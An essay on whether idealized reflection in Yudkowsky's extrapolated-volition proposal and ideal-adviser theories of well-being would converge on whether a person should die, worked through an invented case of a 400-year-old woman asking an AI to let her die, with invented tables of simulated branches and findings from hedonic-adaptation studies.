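# Whether Idealized Reflection on Living or Dying Reaches One Answer, and What an AI Should Do If It Does Not

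## What would it mean to ask a person's extrapolated volition about dying?

A person's extrapolated volition is what she would want if she knew more, thought for longer and were more the person she wishes to be. The term comes from the theory of artificial intelligence, where *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposed that a machine powerful enough to remake the world should act on what people would want under those conditions, not simply on what they ask for. By then, moral philosophers had studied a closely related idea, the ideal adviser, for more than a century. An ideal adviser is a fully informed, rational version of a person whose advice to the actual person determines or reveals what is good for her.

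Both ideas work best when reflection leads to one answer, as it often does. Someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, would want water as soon as she learned of her mistake. It is harder to say what reflection would do to a wish to die. Longer thought might confirm the wish or dissolve it, and the outcome might depend on which arguments the person met first, which experiences she imagined, or how someone worded the choice. An AI able to grant or refuse the wish would then face several reflective answers, and granting the wish is irreversible.

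### From Fred's diamond to the definition

Yudkowsky introduces volition with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. Yudkowsky explains in four ways why giving Fred box A would not help him. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it. He would predictably wish he had chosen box B, whereas he would be satisfied if he had chosen it. He wanted the box with the diamond all along. And he would have asked for box B had he known the facts.

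The four descriptions amount to much the same thing for boxes, but they differ for death. Barring an afterlife, a person who dies by mistake is not disappointed and does not look back. Only the mistake of living on can produce regret, so a test that counted regrets would be biased against living on. The other two descriptions, what the person was really after and what she would have chosen had she known, still apply if she dies.

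To ask a person's extrapolated volition about dying, an AI would need a model of her mind and a procedure for improving the model. The procedure approximates an ideal that Yudkowsky describes as a series of upgrades to a real mind. Someone inserts new knowledge, has the person think for a year, and sees what her opinion becomes after fifty years of growing up.

Yudkowsky's definition describes what humankind as a whole would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Knowing more corrects factual mistakes such as Fred's. A man who wants to die because he wrongly believes his illness is untreatable is making the same kind of mistake. Thinking faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking smarter, helps us find better means to the same end. A woman who wants to die so as to stop burdening her family might, after another week's thought, find a way to relieve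 them without dying.

Becoming more the person one wishes to be is a deeper change, because it alters motives. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others but really out of hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, he would reject the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. A wish to die would be left out in the same way if it rested on self-contempt that the person disowns. A wish to live might be left out too, if it rested on a terror of death that she considers beneath her.

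The remaining clauses govern how the extrapolation runs and how its results combine. People are to have "grown up farther together", so the procedure should not model someone deciding alone. Other people matter a good deal to a choice about dying, since friends argue, persuade and grieve. The definition counts only wishes that converge as the extrapolation proceeds and that cohere across people, and it gives a strong, settled wish more weight than a weak, confused one. Finally, the procedure should extrapolate and interpret our wishes as we would want it to. Fred can have a desire that he does not want included in his volition, and the procedure may rewrite itself if people would want that.

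Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, reduces the scheme for a single person to more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. It also restricts the extrapolation to arguments that the person would, on reflection, accept as valid. This excludes inputs that change a mind without giving it any reason, such as a rotating pattern of pixels that in effect hacks the brain.

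### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky named three ways in which an extrapolated volition can be hard to use, and warned that the measures were ad hoc.

Spread is the degree to which the volition is unpredictable or has several probable outcomes. Yudkowsky's example is a person with a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. A similar example about death would be a person who, after every improvement, would choose to die in 30 per cent of the ways her reflection might go. Yudkowsky says such a figure could come from true quantum chance, facts that are fixed but unknown, or calculations too large to carry out. In the last two cases, the spread may partly reflect the AI's ignorance rather than her volition.

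Muddle is self-contradiction in a person's volition. For example, a muddled person would not want a banana if she got it, but would complain if she didn't. Her volition about death is muddled if she would beg to live on hearing that she was to die tonight, but beg to die on hearing that she was to live. More computing power would not help, because even a perfect prediction of her volition could contain the contradiction.

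Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the current self, the person before any idealization. The man with the treatable illness is a short distance from his volition, since he would agree as soon as a doctor told him. At medium distance, the person would need long education and argument before the conclusion became obvious in retrospect. A woman who now dreads death might need decades of it before she saw her life as complete. At long distance, the current self cannot understand the verdict. This might happen if the woman's successor, with a vastly enlarged mind, wanted her to die for reasons that no human concept fits. A distant volition can still have no spread, because every version of her might agree on something she cannot understand.

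Yudkowsky meant all this chiefly for humanity's joint volition. He thought the process could end with individual volition but not start there, because a scheme that started with separate individuals could never revise the rules for how they affect one another. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes the proposal as a goal for an extremely advanced AI, and not for anyone's first attempt at building one. Applying it to one person's request to die therefore extends it. On the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author call the one-person version "Personal CEV" and suggest that extrapolating humanity's volition might require at least part of that work anyway.

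Extrapolated volition is harder to apply to one person than to a population. Yudkowsky expected some predictions about a population to be much more reliable than predictions about a single member of it, and imagined an AI 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on some proposition. Individual differences cannot average out in this way when the prediction is about one woman deciding whether to die. The clause about wishes that cohere also concerns many people, so it does not apply directly to her. To use it, somebody must first decide to treat the different courses her reflection might take as though they were different voters.

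### The ideal adviser

The older idea is that a person's good lies in what she would want if she understood her options. Sidgwick (1874), in *Methods of Ethics*, considered the view that a man's good is "what he would now desire and seek on the whole" if he accurately foresaw and vividly imagined the consequences of every course open to him. John Rawls, in 1971, identified a person's good with the plan of life she would settle on after careful reflection in light of all the relevant facts, and Richard Brandt defended a similar account in 1979. In Peter Railton's version, which Loeb (1995) quotes, the good is what a person "would want himself to want" if he had full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. Rosati (1995) named such views "Ideal Advisor" views and criticized them, as David Sobel had the year before. The criticism continued in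 2025 with Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*.

crazy88 and the co-author use a trip to the cinema to explain why Railton doubles the word "want". Someone who wants to see a film should look up the times, but her fully informed counterpart already knows them and has no wish to look them up. So we ask the counterpart what she would want for the person who lacks her knowledge. In the case of dying, we would ask her whether the actual woman should die, not whether she herself would want to go on as the counterpart.

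The same two writers separate idealization from extrapolation. An idealized agent is a version of the person with certain stipulated features, perhaps perfect logic and unlimited speed of thought, and it does not matter how she acquired them. An extrapolated agent is what the person would become after particular changes or experiences, and she need not be ideal in any respect. The difference affects whether there is one answer. "The fully informed Ada" seems to describe one person, whereas extrapolation has to start somewhere and follow a route, and if many routes are acceptable, they may lead to many different people.

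It also matters whether the extrapolation is a theory of what is good for someone or only a method of finding it out. David Enoch illustrates the difference with a watch, in a comparison that Sobel (2009) reports and disputes in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. People change a watch's battery because a good battery makes the reading more reliable, and the time is what it is whatever the watch reads. If the reading *made* it that time, they would have no such reason to change the battery. Enoch concludes that anyone who idealizes a person's desires had better think those desires track a good that exists independently of them. Sobel replies that information improves a desire in another way, by giving the person an accurate grasp of what the option would be like. He compares this to a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream. The experimenters cleanse her palate and vary the order of the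 flavours, even though only her own liking makes a flavour her favourite.

Suppose a hundred careful extrapolations of one person disagree about whether she should die. If the extrapolations are only evidence of what is good for her, most or all of them may be wrong, but there is still a right answer, and the task is to find a more accurate procedure. If they constitute her good, there may be no further fact for a better procedure to discover. Arbital offers a theory that identifies what is right, for a given person at a given moment, with the fixed result of extrapolating that person. A persistent split would cast doubt on the assumption that the result is fixed. *Personal CEV*, by crazy88 and a co-author, presents only a method, which can be useful without answering every case. *On the limits of idealized values* is more sceptical. It doubts that hypothetical selves can supply an authoritative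 standard at all, and holds that people must partly create themselves instead of approximating someone they "would become". On that view, a split among the extrapolations would not be very surprising.

### Four questions about mortality

"Does she want to die?" can mean at least four things:

- whether to die now;
- whether to die at some time;
- whether to keep the option to die, meaning the standing ability to end her life, whether or not she ever uses it;
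- whether to accept compulsory immortality, meaning indefinite life without that option, if no other kind of continued life were on offer.

A yes to dying now implies a yes to dying at some time, but few other answers follow from one another. One woman may hope to live for ever and still insist on being able to die. Another may want her life to end at a thousand but not want the means to end it before then, for fear of using them in a bad decade. Someone who wants the option may still accept life without it if the alternative is death today. Writers on the subject easily shift from one of these questions to another. Yudkowsky remarks that the present background rule, that people age, weaken and die, is the diametric opposite of what he would prefer. He is objecting to compulsory death, which leaves open whether anyone should be able to choose death in a world without that rule.

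### Ada's hundred branches

Ada, an invented case, is 400 years old, healthy and not in distress. An AI maintains her body, and she has repeatedly asked it to let her die. Her health and calm rule out the easiest explanations of such a request, and the repetition rules out a passing mood. The AI uses a good model of her mind to simulate 100 branches of her reflection. Each branch starts from the present Ada, goes through arguments and experiences in its own order, and ends in a verdict. In this example, the branches disagree as follows.

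| Branches | Die now? | Die at some time? | Keep the option to die? | Accept compulsory immortality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 27 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 9 | no | no | yes | no |
| 9 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 7 | no | no | no | yes |

The branches split 48 to 52 on whether Ada should die now. Yet 75 want her to die at some time, 84 would refuse compulsory immortality, and 93 want her to keep the option of dying. An AI would find enormous spread if it asked only about dying now, and near-agreement if it asked only about the option. It should not treat that near-agreement as support for Ada's actual request, because 45 of the 93 branches do not want her to die now.

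The even split could have several causes. Yudkowsky notes that people often disagree because they guess differently about simple facts or solve a problem badly, and that knowing more and thinking faster would bring them together. The same holds for Ada's branches. If some vote for death because they expect her memory to fail within a century, and others have seen a sound forecast that it will not, the AI can remove this disagreement by showing all of them the forecast and running them again. More information about Ada herself could also help, because a coarse model of her mind may make the verdicts vary where a more detailed one would not.

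Other disagreement would remain. Two branches may accept the same forecast of the next four centuries, including the friendships and the tedium, but one may see a life extended after it was already complete while the other sees more of a good thing. They may also differ over what kind of person Ada should wish to be. Yudkowsky observes that uncertainty about that one decision can affect millions of others, so extrapolating a person's wish to be better may widen the range of answers as easily as narrow it. A branch in which she comes to admire people who can let go will value a fifth century differently from one in which she comes to admire curiosity.

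Reflection is path dependent when its verdict depends on the route it took as well as on what the branch knew at the end. The clearest sign would be two branches that met the same facts, arguments and simulated experiences in different orders and reached opposite answers about dying now. If two branches differ because one never saw the memory forecast, that branch was badly informed, and the difference is not evidence of path dependence.

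Non-convergence is the stronger claim that the acceptable branches do not all reach the same verdict, however long they run. The AI cannot observe this directly, because it sees only where 100 branches stand after a finite stretch of simulated thought. Branches that disagree after fifty years because they took different routes may agree after five hundred. Non-convergence also does not require path dependence, since two branches with identical histories of argument could reach different answers by pure chance. Which branches count as acceptable can decide a vote as close as 48 to 52. If someone struck out five branches from the larger side, on the ground that an argument in them had swayed Ada without giving her a reason, the majority would favour death by 48 to 47.

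## Can any simulated self know both living on and being dead?

An ideal adviser has to know what each option would be like from the inside, as well as the facts about it. Sobel argues that without that knowledge, a person desires what she falsely imagines the option to be, rather than the option itself.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how the theory ends up requiring the adviser to have experienced every life open to the person. The adviser first needs information about the option, then about every alternative, and then enough intelligence to take it all in. This is still not enough, because someone can know a great deal about two films and not know how they would affect her until she has watched them. Ada's possible lives include a fifth century among old friends, a fifth century alone, and a life that stops tonight. An AI could try to simulate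 either century for her, but it has nothing to simulate for the time after she dies.

### Report, sequence and amnesia

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, builds on two claims: a person can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life may leave her unable to experience another without bias. The first claim has to hold only for some lives. Nobody has to live through a day of beatings to know that a day with a good book is better, but a century spent as someone with quite different attachments seems a plausible example of a life that can be judged only by living it.

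The easiest way for the AI to give the adviser this knowledge is to simulate each life separately and describe it. The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that descriptions can provide such knowledge even about a fruit. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* explains that someone who hears that durian smells like dead rats, or that people either love it or despise it, still does not know what it is like or how she would value it. How an adviser interprets a report can also depend on what came before it. A branch of Ada that has just imagined two lonely centuries may dread "a quiet life", while a branch that has just imagined two crowded ones may welcome it.

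Alternatively, the adviser could live the lives one after another. Sobel objects that someone who has kissed many people cannot experience another kiss as she would have experienced her first. His ice-cream tasters only had to cleanse their palates between flavours, but living a life has more lasting effects than tasting a flavour. Ten lives can be lived in 3,628,800 different orders, and an adviser who has lived them in one order can no longer come to them fresh in another.

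Loeb added that repetition alone might make the adviser bored, bitter or indifferent. This is especially a problem for questions about long life, because boredom is part of what the adviser has to judge. If Ada's adviser sampled ten versions of the next four centuries, she would be 4,400 years old before advising Ada. The sampling might leave her tired of living even if none of those lives would have tired Ada.

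To keep the lives apart, Sobel considers an adviser who forgets everything else before she begins each life and recovers all the memories at the end. He thinks this is the most plausible version, but still objects to it. Remembering a life after hundreds of others is very different from living it, so the memories may not equip her to judge it. The process might also drive her insane. Stipulating that she stays sane may not help, because anyone similar enough to Ada to speak for her might go insane too.

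Amnesia stops one life from affecting how the adviser experiences the next, but order can matter again when her memories return. She has to recall the lives in some order, and the first may set the standard for the others. An AI could reduce the problem by letting her relive any two lives, with amnesia each time, as often as she needs to compare them. That might work if she only had to say which life *felt* better, because how pleasant a life felt is a fact about that life, and different advisers could report it alike. But Ada's extrapolated volition concerns what she would want, and she may not want the most pleasant life. If it were the life of a cheerful murderer, Ada would presumably refuse it. The adviser therefore has to use her own values, which depend on who she has become.

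### Too many voices

Sobel also objects that idealization produces too many versions of a person. A person's outlook changes with time, so fully informed versions of Ada at 40, 400 and 800 may give conflicting advice. Choosing one of them looks arbitrary. Combining them requires a way to weigh their preferences against each other, and the assumption that they would all agree needs its own defence. Yudkowsky is comfortable with having many versions, and thinks an AI should consult as many as it can model, perhaps as members of a simulated parliament.

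When the question is whether to die, it is unclear whether the chorus should include Ada at 800, because she will exist only if Ada lives on. Including her gives a vote to someone whose existence is what is being decided, but excluding her ignores the only Ada who would know what the extra centuries were like.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues against the idea that a single adviser could survey all the lives together. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, explains the argument by contrasting a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness. Unlike choosing licorice ice cream over peach, which leaves a person's tastes as they were, choosing between these lives also means choosing which feelings she will develop and which she will lose. She can fully appreciate either life only if she is already the right sort of person for it.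 An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

Shemmer thinks the objection succeeds against the usual statement of the theory, because the adviser would have to occupy conflicting points of view at once. Comparing the two lives is unlike comparing chocolate and strawberry, which people can do without tasting both at once. The same taster remembers both flavours, whereas the two lives produce different people to do the remembering. Norlin is not persuaded that Rosati has shown the adviser to be impossible. He also points out that her target is *full* information. She might accept an adviser who knew only as much as the actual person could know. Such an adviser would still be recognizably Ada, but she would know only some lives, and the AI's choice of which to show her could decide the verdict.

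Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's broader worry that the limits removed from an ideal adviser "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Limited time may be one of these limits. Suppose Ada loves a few friends partly because she could not have had every friendship. An adviser who has had them all may not understand why Ada would live on for these people, or why she might be ready to die once they were gone.

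### What a comparison with death could rest on

A simulation can include the approach of death, such as the last conversation, the fear or relief, and the moment of losing consciousness. It can also show Ada how her friends would grieve. But even with more computing power, it could not show her what being dead is like because, barring an afterlife, being dead is not like anything.

Epicurus, the Greek philosopher who made pleasure the measure of a good life, argued that being dead cannot be bad for the person who has died, because good and bad require sensation and death ends it. On his view, Ada can compare only how her life goes while she is alive. He also held that someone who understands pleasure would get no more of it from unlimited time than from limited time. By this account, Ada would lose nothing by dying tonight, but she would gain nothing either, since she is not in distress and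 would not be there to enjoy any relief.

Thomas Nagel, in his 1970 essay *Death*, answered that a misfortune need not be felt. People can betray a man who never finds out. An intelligent adult can suffer a brain injury that leaves him as contented as a well-fed infant, and he has still lost a great deal. Death is bad, on Nagel's account, because it deprives a person of the goods that more life would have brought. The comparison is between two lives, one of which is longer:

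*cost of dying tonight = value of Ada's life if she lives on − value of her life if it ends tonight.*

If the extra centuries would add 20 units of good, dying is 20 units worse for her than living on, and if they would contain more bad than good and total −20, dying is 20 units better. To value death, the AI therefore needs a good forecast of the life she would miss, not a sample of being dead. All the difficulties of sampling that life also make it harder to value death.

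The deprivation account also needs a zero point, which comparisons between lived experiences do not supply. Suppose the adviser ranks a lively fifth century of life above a dull one, and a dull one above a lonely one. Death could still rank above all three, below all three, or in either gap between them. To place it, she must decide which of those centuries would be better than nothing. An AI could ask a branch which hours of a simulated century she would rather have spent in dreamless sleep. Her answer would be some evidence, although people value sleep partly because they expect to wake up.

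Epicurus and Nagel can agree about everything a simulation would show and still disagree about whether Ada loses anything by dying. Two of her branches could live through identical centuries and disagree about this only because one found Epicurus convincing and the other Nagel.

### Polling the survivors

If the branches are to report on long life as it would really be, the AI may have to give them the option to die, because many of the lives being compared include that option. But a branch that chooses to die cannot answer later questions.

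Suppose the 48 branches of Ada that favour dying now are allowed to die in simulation, and the other 52 live for another century. The AI then asks the survivors whether they are glad they did, and 47 say yes. That is 90 per cent of those who answer, but only 47 per cent of the original hundred. Since anywhere from none to all of the missing 48 might have come to be glad, the share that would have been glad could be anything from 47 to 95 per cent. A poll of the survivors mainly samples branches that already wanted to live, and a count of regrets would have the opposite bias, because only the other five survivors could report any.

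The AI could run second copies of the 48 branches, without the means to die, and question them after the same century. That would fill the gap in the numbers, but the copies would have been compelled to live, which was not one of the options the original branches chose between. If the copies were glad afterwards, they might have discovered that their wish to die was mistaken, or they might have adapted to something they could not change. If they were miserable, being refused death might be the cause.

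### Would centuries change the chooser?

Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices whose outcomes change the person evaluating them. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say it is wonderful, but they are now vampires, and nobody can know what it is like without becoming one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two ways such an experience changes a person. It teaches her something she could not have learned without it, and it alters her central preferences and goals. Falling in love for the first time can do both.

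Another four centuries would very likely be such a change for someone of 40. This is less clear for Ada, who has already lived through four centuries and might find a fifth much like the fourth. But a person can also change gradually, without a single transforming event, and five hundred years of simulated argument could change her more than her actual life has. By the time a branch knows what a long future is like, she may therefore have become someone whose preferences are no longer Ada's.

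Paul concludes that the ordinary way of choosing, in which a person imagines each outcome and picks the one she values most, fails here. She suggests that people choose instead by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. This is an odd way to decide whether to die, because death reveals no new self, and so any value placed on discovery always favors living on.

In *Religious Experience, Voluntarist Reasons, and the Transformative Experience Puzzle*, Chan (2016) reports the usual reply that decision theory already has a way to handle uncertainty. A person who does not know how much she would value an outcome can assign probabilities to different values. Richard Pettigrew has developed this reply in detail. Suppose Ada's branches suggest a 60 per cent chance that she would come to value a fifth century at 10, and a 40 per cent chance that she would value it at −5, where zero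 means living it is no better or worse than not living it. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, so she should live on.

This seems a good answer to Ada's ignorance but a weaker one to the change in her values, because the 10 is the score she would give after she had adapted. Perhaps the present Ada regards that future contentment as complacency and would score the same century at −2. With the same forecast, the expected value then becomes 0.6 × (−2) − 0.4 × 5 = −3.2, and she should die.

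Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* illustrates the general difficulty with the example of a woman who would prefer being single if she married, and would prefer being married if she stayed single. Her preferences give no stable standard, because she would prefer whichever option she did not choose. Ada's choice between living on and dying is different, because she can judge it afterwards only if she lives on.

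### Letting the current self judge

Yudkowsky's reply to Sobel is to judge each predicted experience by the person's current values. He doubts that the verdict a person would give after leading a life is always the right one. If he became addicted to heroin, he would predictably think it a great idea, but he does not want an AI to give him heroin for that reason. His current values can include a wish that his later self get some of what that self newly desires, so they need not reject every change. Yudkowsky admits that he has not worked out how a volition could give weight to future selves in this way without adopting their cravings at full strength.

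The proposal does avoid the order effects in Sobel's sampling, because no adviser ages or gets bored during the process. If Ada's present values are used to judge a fixed set of forecasts, and the forecasts do not alter those values, the order in which the AI computed them makes no difference.

But the choice of starting point now matters much more. Ada's present values are the product of four centuries of events that happened in one order. Suppose that ten years ago she wanted to live, but her closest friend has since died and she now wants to die. The AI could give the same forecasts to the Ada of ten years ago and the Ada of today, and get opposite verdicts. It might start from the Ada who is making the request, since she chose that date and the AI did not. That would make manipulation harder than if the AI could choose the order of a hundred simulated lives, but it would not show that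 her values today are a better guide to her good than her values a decade ago.

Ada may also have no current view about some of the people she could become. To extend her values to those cases she would have to reflect, and her reflection would again have to follow some path. Holding her values fixed would avoid this, but it would exclude growth she might welcome. For example, a woman of 20 who despised quiet contentment could veto a happy old age. Extrapolated volition also includes what Ada would want if she were more the person she wishes to be, so it has to change her present values at least somewhat. Yudkowsky's reply removes one source of path dependence, but much of the rest now comes from the choice of which Ada to start with and how far to let her change.

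### Who is in the simulation?

Yudkowsky adds that the model of a person's possible lives should be abstract, so that the AI does not create people while deciding whether to create them. Iain M. Banks named this the Simming Problem in his novel *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). A simulation detailed enough to predict individuals reliably may contain individuals who hope and suffer, and switching it off may kill them.

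The warning conflicts with the demand for inside knowledge. If Sobel is right that a person can judge some lives only by living them, an abstract model will leave out something the adviser needs, but a model that includes it may have experiences of its own. Yudkowsky concedes he has no good account of how an unconscious model could hold accurate values about conscious experience. He compares the task to predicting how things get wet without modelling any water.

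Running 100 branches of Ada for fifty years each would produce 5,000 years of experience, if the branches experience anything. Some of Banks's civilizations think it harmless to end such lives instantly and without warning, which is close to what Epicurus would have said. On Nagel's account, ending a branch would deprive it of whatever good its future held. The AI would then have ended 100 lives to find out whether one person should die, including the lives of 52 branches that had just concluded they did not want to die now.

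## Would an idealized self judge the ordinary self better off dead?

Suppose one of Ada's branches has spent thousands of simulated years becoming wiser, quicker and more closely attached to other people than any human has ever been. The AI asks her about the present Ada, and she answers that such a limited creature would be better off dead. This is the last of Sobel's four objections to ideal advisers.

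In crazy88 and the co-author's version, the adviser gets used to a far richer existence than the actual person's. She then sees that person's life much as we might see our own after an accident that left us with severe mental damage. Struck by how much is missing, she concludes that the person would be better off dead. But the life may contain far more good than bad, and if it does, her advice does not reveal what is good for the person living it.

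It is a mistake to infer "worse than nothing" from "much worse than my life". Suppose Ada's next century is worth 20, the adviser's is worth 100, and death is worth 0. Ada's century is worth 80 less than the adviser's but 20 more than death, and only the comparison with death bears on whether she should die. Nagel's brain-injured man has suffered a great loss, but he may still be better off alive. Ada has not lost anything, because she never had the adviser's life.

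An adviser can recommend death without being at fault. crazy88 and the co-author accept that death is sometimes of value to a person. An adviser who foresaw centuries of unrelievable pain could recommend death for that reason alone, and she would say the same if her own life were dull. Sobel worries about a verdict that would change with the adviser's own circumstances, even if Ada's future stayed the same.

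### Putting the adviser in Ada's place

Under Railton's formula, the adviser considers what she would want for Ada, not for herself, which might seem to prevent the mistake. She has to suppose she will be in Ada's place, with Ada's abilities and prospects, so she won't recommend pleasures that only an enhanced mind could enjoy.

Railton's formula does not remove the bias, and may even encourage it. The formula settles whose life the advice is about, but not the standard the adviser uses to judge that life. For the adviser, being in Ada's place would mean losing most of her mind, which is the comparison Sobel fears. Rosati also notes that not everything a fully informed person might want herself to want is part of her good. An adviser could want Ada to die because the adviser is embarrassed by her own origins.

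Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, gives the adviser the narrower task of rating only how satisfying each life felt to the person living it. On his view, an adviser who later decides that a barely satisfying life was not satisfying at all has misremembered it. But his adviser ranks lives by comparing them in pairs, with two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. If Ada's ordinary century were compared with a thousand enhanced ones, it would lose every time and finish last with no points. That wouldn't show that it fell below the zero point needed for a comparison with death. Campbell also concedes that the region around that zero point is fuzzy.

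### Would a better-built volition register a loss?

Yudkowsky, commenting on the essay by crazy88 and the co-author, suspects that the objection depends on a known quirk of human judgement. According to prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice, people rate outcomes as gains or losses from their current position, and a loss hurts roughly 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. Experimenters can exploit these ratings to lead people into circular preferences. Yudkowsky argues that any usable volition must therefore convert the ratings into consistent values for outcomes. The resulting volition would not see Ada's life as a huge fall from its own position. It would also model Ada accurately and know that she would experience improvements as large, joyful gains.

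Loss aversion alone would not make the adviser prefer death. From the adviser's position at 100, Ada's century is a loss of 80 and death is a loss of 100. If losses count 2.25 times, these become −180 and −225, so Ada's century is still better. The order reverses only if the adviser scores Ada's life as a loss relative to her own but scores death at 0, perhaps because nobody would be there to feel the loss. By that reasoning she should not count the −180 either, because Ada does not feel it.

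Yudkowsky's repair would rule out this double standard, but it would still allow an adviser who has consistently raised her idea of what makes life worth living. She may have come to think that anyone's life is worth less than nothing without a certain depth of understanding. She could then predict Ada's joy perfectly and still give it little weight. Making her preferences consistent does not settle whether she has discovered something about Ada's life or only acquired more demanding tastes.

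gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument, dismisses the idea of an ideal system that despises us and wishes us dead as obvious anthropomorphism. That is fair if the adviser is an impersonal system for ranking lives. It is less convincing about extrapolated volition, which is supposed to speak for Ada because it develops from her. A model with no human habits of comparison would avoid the bias, but there would be less reason to regard its verdict as hers.

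### Raising Ada instead

Another commenter replies that the obvious advice would be to raise the ordinary person to the adviser's level. The commenter argues that this should always be possible, because someone must already have enhanced a copy of her to create the adviser, and the AI need only repeat the process on the original.

The reply adds a third option, enhancing Ada, that Sobel's adviser seems to overlook. But predicting what an enhanced Ada would say may be much easier than creating her. If the AI used an abstract model to avoid creating a conscious person, it may have no process it could repeat to enhance the real Ada. Ada may also refuse. She might regard 5,000 years of improvement as being replaced, and the adviser would then have to compare ordinary life with death. If the adviser still ranked death higher, the offer of enhancement would have hidden the adviser's bias only while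 Ada was willing to accept it.

### Ada after 1, 50 and 5,000 years

A branch's advice can depend on when the AI questions it. Suppose the AI enhances one branch of Ada and, after 1, 50 and 5,000 simulated years, asks it about her next ordinary century. Each time, the AI gives it the same correct forecast of that century, which is worth 20 by Ada's present standards. The branch subtracts a penalty that grows with the gap between that century and its own level of existence, and it always values death at 0. The table uses invented numbers and two possible penalties.

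| Simulated years | Branch's own level | Gap | Score if the penalty is a quarter of the gap | Score if the penalty is the square root of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 4 | 19 | 18 |
| 50 | 56 | 36 | 11 | 14 |
| 5,000 | 504 | 484 | −101 | −2 |

With either penalty, the branch advises life after 1 and 50 years, and death after 5,000. *It must be awful for them*, a study of how people rate health conditions, describes a feature of prospect theory in which gains and losses have a diminishing effect as they get further from the status quo. The square root reflects this feature and delays the reversal from a gap of 80 to a gap of 400. If the penalty could never reach 20, no amount of enhancement would make the branch advise death.

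The verdict may have changed because the branch learned something in 5,000 years that bears on Ada's century, so the change does not yet prove path dependence. To check, the AI could let the branch live an ordinary life for another simulated century, with its memory intact, and ask again. If the branch then advised life but could name nothing new it had learned, its position had probably produced the earlier verdict. In that case, two branches could know the same things and still disagree because one lived its ordinary century before the enhancement and the other lived it afterwards.

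Consulting many idealized versions of a person may not help. crazy88 and a co-author favour a parliament in which versions extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths vote and trade. They think this escapes Sobel's other objections, but concede that the objection that an idealized self might judge the ordinary self better off dead plausibly still applies. Voting can cancel errors that point in different directions, but not an error that all the members share. A hundred versions enhanced for 5,000 years might all advise death because of a shared error, and their agreement would look like convergence.

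If the AI mixes the stages, the result depends on the parliament's rules. If it gives one seat to each stage in the table, life wins two to one under either penalty. If it adds the scores instead, the total under the first penalty is 19 + 11 − 101 = −71, so death wins, and the total under the second is 18 + 14 − 2 = 30, so life wins.

Another proposal from the comments is to fix the criteria before the simulation starts, for example as a weighted average of longevity, happiness and influence on the world. This would prevent the branch from raising its standards along the way. But giving longevity a large weight would already largely answer Ada's question.

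### Judging a life with a disability

We can't interview a person after 5,000 years of enhancement, but researchers have asked healthy people to judge lives they see as much more limited than their own. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) studied 49 people whose kidneys had failed and who needed a machine to filter their blood three times a week, each matched with a healthy person of similar age and education and the same race and sex. For a week, handheld computers prompted participants at random moments to rate their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

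The patients' mood averaged 0.70 and the healthy group's 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the healthy participants imagined living on dialysis, they predicted an average of −0.38, which is an unpleasant mood, but the patients' typical mood was pleasant. The patients also misjudged what their mood would have been if they had never been ill. They predicted an average of 1.16, well above what the healthy group recorded.

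Only about a third of the patients invited agreed to take part, although those who declined described their usual mood similarly. Riis and colleagues could not rule out that patients had lowered their standards for calling a moment "very pleasant", though they doubted it. They also point out that people value meaning, achievement and identity as well as mood. So the study shows how badly someone can misjudge from outside what a life feels like, but not that kidney failure does people no harm.

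Ada's adviser has an advantage over the healthy volunteers because she remembers being Ada, so people who have recovered from a condition are a closer match for her. *Misremembering colostomies?* reports a survey of 195 people who had undergone a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Surgeons had since restored normal bowel function in 100 of them. The researchers used a time trade-off, which measures how much of their remaining life people would give up to be free of a condition. The former patients rated life with a colostomy much lower than the current patients did.

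However, the former patients may be accurately remembering a worse experience, because their colostomies were temporary. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients for six months, starting a week after the operation, and report that people adapted to permanent colostomies but not to temporary ones. This finding also complicates the proposal to raise Ada to the adviser's level, because she might find it harder to be content with the life she has if she knew that enhancement was always available.

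People also adapt to good fortune. Frederick and Loewenstein's *Hedonic adaptation* (1999) reviews research on increases in wealth and improvements in appearance, as well as on imprisonment and disability. After 5,000 years, the adviser may take her abilities for granted and enjoy an ordinary day little more than Ada does. She could still believe she was far happier than Ada, just as the patients overestimated how happy good health would have made them.

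Outsiders can err in either direction. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, report that people in pain rate life with pain lower than people without pain do. They had expected outsiders to underestimate how bad a condition is when it has no clear outward sign. Ada is healthy and calm. If she suffers from a weariness that does not show, an adviser who no longer feels it might recommend life too quickly.

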